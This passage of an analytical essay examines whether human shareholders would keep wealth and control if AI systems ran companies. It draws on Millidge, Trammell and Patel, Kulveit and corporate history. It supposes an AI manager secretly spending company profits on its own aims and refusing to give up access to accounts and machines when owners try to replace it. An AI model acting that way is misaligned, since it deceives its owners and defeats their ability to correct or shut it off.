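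He gives several reasons. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories, and may now change again, to computing power and AI systems. Investors cannot buy a piece of everything new, since no fund holds every start-up. Owners also cannot charge the full value of what they supply. A landlord knew how much wheat a field would yield but not what a factory on it could earn, so the industrialist kept part of the gain.

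Even small losses of this kind add up. Suppose that 1 per cent of all value passes to new holders in each round of investment. The original owners' share after *n* rounds is then 0.99ⁿ, which falls to a half after about 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 229.

Millidge expects each round to take less time when the economy grows faster, because new wealth then replaces old wealth sooner. The table shows how large this effect is if new holders receive a fixed part of the original owners' gains each year and everyone reinvests what they get.

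| Part of the owners' gains that leaks | Years until their share halves, at 5% growth | Years until their share halves, at 100% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,455 | 138 |
| 10% | 145 | 14 |
| 50% | 29 | 2.4 |

At ordinary growth rates, a 1 per cent leak would take more than a thousand years to halve the owners' share. But Millidge thinks leaks are much larger in practice, and that established owners probably receive less than half of all value. Owners would also spend some of their profits on living, so any rival who reinvested everything would catch up sooner.

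Owners can become much richer even as their share of all wealth shrinks. With 100 per cent growth and a 10 per cent leak, the original owners would hold only 60 per cent of all wealth after ten years, but they would be about 613 times as rich as at the start. Millidge thinks a similar outcome is plausible, in which nearly everyone lives in abundance while the human share of the economy falls towards zero.

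People as a whole would lose their share of the wealth only if it passed to holders who are not human. The industrialists who displaced the aristocrats were people, and so are the founders who get rich from start-ups today. AI systems could become holders of wealth only if they had a legal way to own property, or controlled a company that nobody effectively owned. The A-corp would not give them a legal way to own property, because Arbel and colleagues would require it to have identifiable human owners. The systems would also have to keep their earnings instead of passing them to an owner, and their aims would have to survive updates and copying long enough to build a fortune. Courts or force would then have to protect that fortune from people who wanted it back.

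An AI manager could achieve much of this without legal ownership. If nobody can tell what it does with a company's money, it can keep the profits in the company and spend them on its own aims while the shareholders still own everything on paper. The shareholders would then lose wealth because they had lost control, so Millidge's argument about dilution would depend on his argument about control.

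### Owners who keep the returns

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect capital to stay with its owners. Capital has so far needed workers, and a third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so the owners of capital have received only 20 to 40 per cent of national income in developed countries. Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all the work, additional machines will stay useful, and the owners' share of income will rise towards 100 per cent.

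Trammell and Patel also think the leaks would largely stop. Founders and early employees now receive much of the wealth from new companies, so it doesn't all go to people who were already rich. But if the entrepreneurs are AI systems, they are capital that people own and can leave to their children. Trammell and Patel therefore disagree with Millidge mainly about whether AI entrepreneurs would have owners.

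In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that their conclusion follows if people remain the main holders of capital, AI systems acquire no substantial property, and everyone continues to respect property claims. He doubts all three assumptions. He also agrees with Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment*, who objects that the human share of capital would fall to zero.

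Even if Trammell and Patel are right, most people would own very little. The richest 1 per cent of American households hold 54 per cent of the public shares that households own, and the poorer half hold 1 per cent. Trammell and Patel expect almost everything to end up with whoever is richest when the change comes, or with their heirs, unless governments tax capital heavily. They also assume AI advisers will eventually make the investment decisions. Their forecast is about who receives the returns, so it could come true even if the owners decided almost nothing.

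### What shareholders received after losing control

Large corporations offer a partial test, because their shareholders lost control of most decisions long ago but kept receiving the income. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) calculates that American shares returned 6.6 per cent a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, which turned one dollar into $3,296 in constant prices.

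Ordinary shareholders could not have demanded any of the money that companies have recently paid out in dividends and share buybacks. Companies in the S&P 500 paid a record $664.9 billion in dividends in the year to September 2025, and buybacks brought the total to $1.685 trillion, according to S&P Global. Worldwide, buybacks alone reached $572 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 26.8 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Investment Week's *Global share buybacks jump 26.8% to $572bn as technology overtakes financials* (2026).

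Shareholders also fared better than Millidge's aristocrats when the economy changed. In 1900, about 80 per cent of the value of listed American companies was in industries that are now small or extinct. Railways shrank from 63 per cent of the market to less than 1 per cent, yet Dimson and colleagues found that railway shares outperformed the market. Means's evidence of management control was strongest for the railways, so shareholders with little control earned good returns in at least that industry.

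These returns do not show that the original owners kept their share of the economy. Someone who held the whole market in 1900 and bought nothing else would have owned a shrinking part of the market as new companies sold shares. The returns also do not show that managers wasted little. In Jensen and Meckling's model, investors who expect waste pay less for the shares, so they can still earn a normal return.

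America was also unusually fortunate. Shares worldwide have returned about 3.5 per cent a year after inflation this century, according to remarks by Paul Marsh in Funds Society. Shareholders in Russian companies lost everything after the revolution of 1917, when the state, rather than the managers, took their property.

### What protected the income

Managers could have kept much more of the money for themselves. Several things discouraged them, and some of these would work less well on an AI system.

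| Protection | How it worked | With AI managers |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Managers who took company property risked losing their own | Shareholders can still sue human directors, who may know less about what happened |
| Competition for capital | Companies that treated investors badly had trouble raising more money | Still works while companies need outside money |
| Managers' own shares | Managers gained when shareholders gained | Fails, so owners depend on the system's aims |
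| Votes in reserve | Directors who paid out too little risked a takeover or a proxy fight | Still works if owners notice the problem and can install another manager |

Companies that need outside capital have to compete for it, whether people or AIs run them. AI developers need enormous sums for data centres, which gives investors some influence over them. But a company that can pay for its own growth no longer has to please investors. Millidge observes that young companies in fast-growing industries often expand out of their own profits, which leaves founders with much more control than investors. If an AI-run company reached this point, its shareholders would have to rely on courts and votes.

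Courts and votes protect shareholders only if people outside the company enforce the result. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, points out that a property right is often just a row in a database that a state or a corporation runs. It has value because the state is able and willing to enforce it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do.)

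Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have looked after their citizens partly because states needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would need its citizens less, as governments that depend on oil revenue do now. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the laws, shareholders might struggle to understand or defend their rights. Their income could then be at risk even if every AI manager served them faithfully.

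In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) think that such fears may be too fatalistic. Developed countries already pay large sums to people whose labour they do not value highly, especially the elderly, so income can continue after someone stops being useful to the economy. But retired people can still vote, and the workers who support them expect to grow old themselves.

### Decisions, income and taking control back

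The owners of AI-run companies could lose the power to make decisions, the income, or the ability to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar distinction for humanity as a whole between relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but lose economic influence, and absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. Bales also distinguishes losing the capacity to build a good life from losing influence over how civilisation develops.

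Corporate history is most informative about who makes a company's decisions. American shareholders gave up most of those decisions and still collected a large income for more than a century, so owners would not necessarily become poor if AI systems ran their companies. But this history is also evidence against the idea that owning shares would keep people in charge, since the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders owned the whole company and could not in practice choose its board.

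The record is weaker evidence about shareholders' income from AI-run firms, because the managers in it were human. They could own shares, fear lawsuits and worry about their next job. They also worked in countries whose governments needed taxpayers and soldiers.

The ability to take back control matters most, because owners who have it may be able to regain the power to make decisions and the right to the income. Shareholders have sometimes kept this ability for long periods without using it, as Rockefeller did at Standard Oil of Indiana. When he removed its chairman, he could find other people to run the company, and its employees kept working. At OpenAI, however, employees threatened to leave when the board replaced the chief executive, and the board's decision lasted less than a week.

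Owners who noticed that an AI manager was failing them would still need another system to replace it, and the old one would have to give up its access to the company's accounts and machines. If it did not, the owners would need technicians, banks or police to cut it off. No proxy fight or takeover has tested whether owners could cut off a manager that ran every part of the business.

Trammell and Ho rank proposals for sharing the wealth from AI by how much control they would give people. A basic income provides money but no say over companies, except through voting for a government that regulates them. A state investment fund lets the government vote as a shareholder and collect dividends wherever a company moves. Giving citizens their own voting shares would let them vote and collect dividends directly. The proposal that ranks highest for control would have citizens own particular machines,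 which they could switch off much as workers withdraw their labour in a strike.

Giving everyone voting shares might leave people with less control than this ranking suggests. If 250 million citizens held equal shares in a company, its ownership would be far more scattered than the Pennsylvania Railroad's, and whoever collected the proxies would probably choose the board. A state fund could vote all the shares together, as Trammell and Ho recognise, but the citizens would then have to control the fund.

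An owner could use an off switch without winning a majority or understanding the business. But an owner who used it alone would give up the income from one machine and hardly affect the company. Like a strike, switching off machines would work only if many people acted together, so free-riding would be a problem here too.
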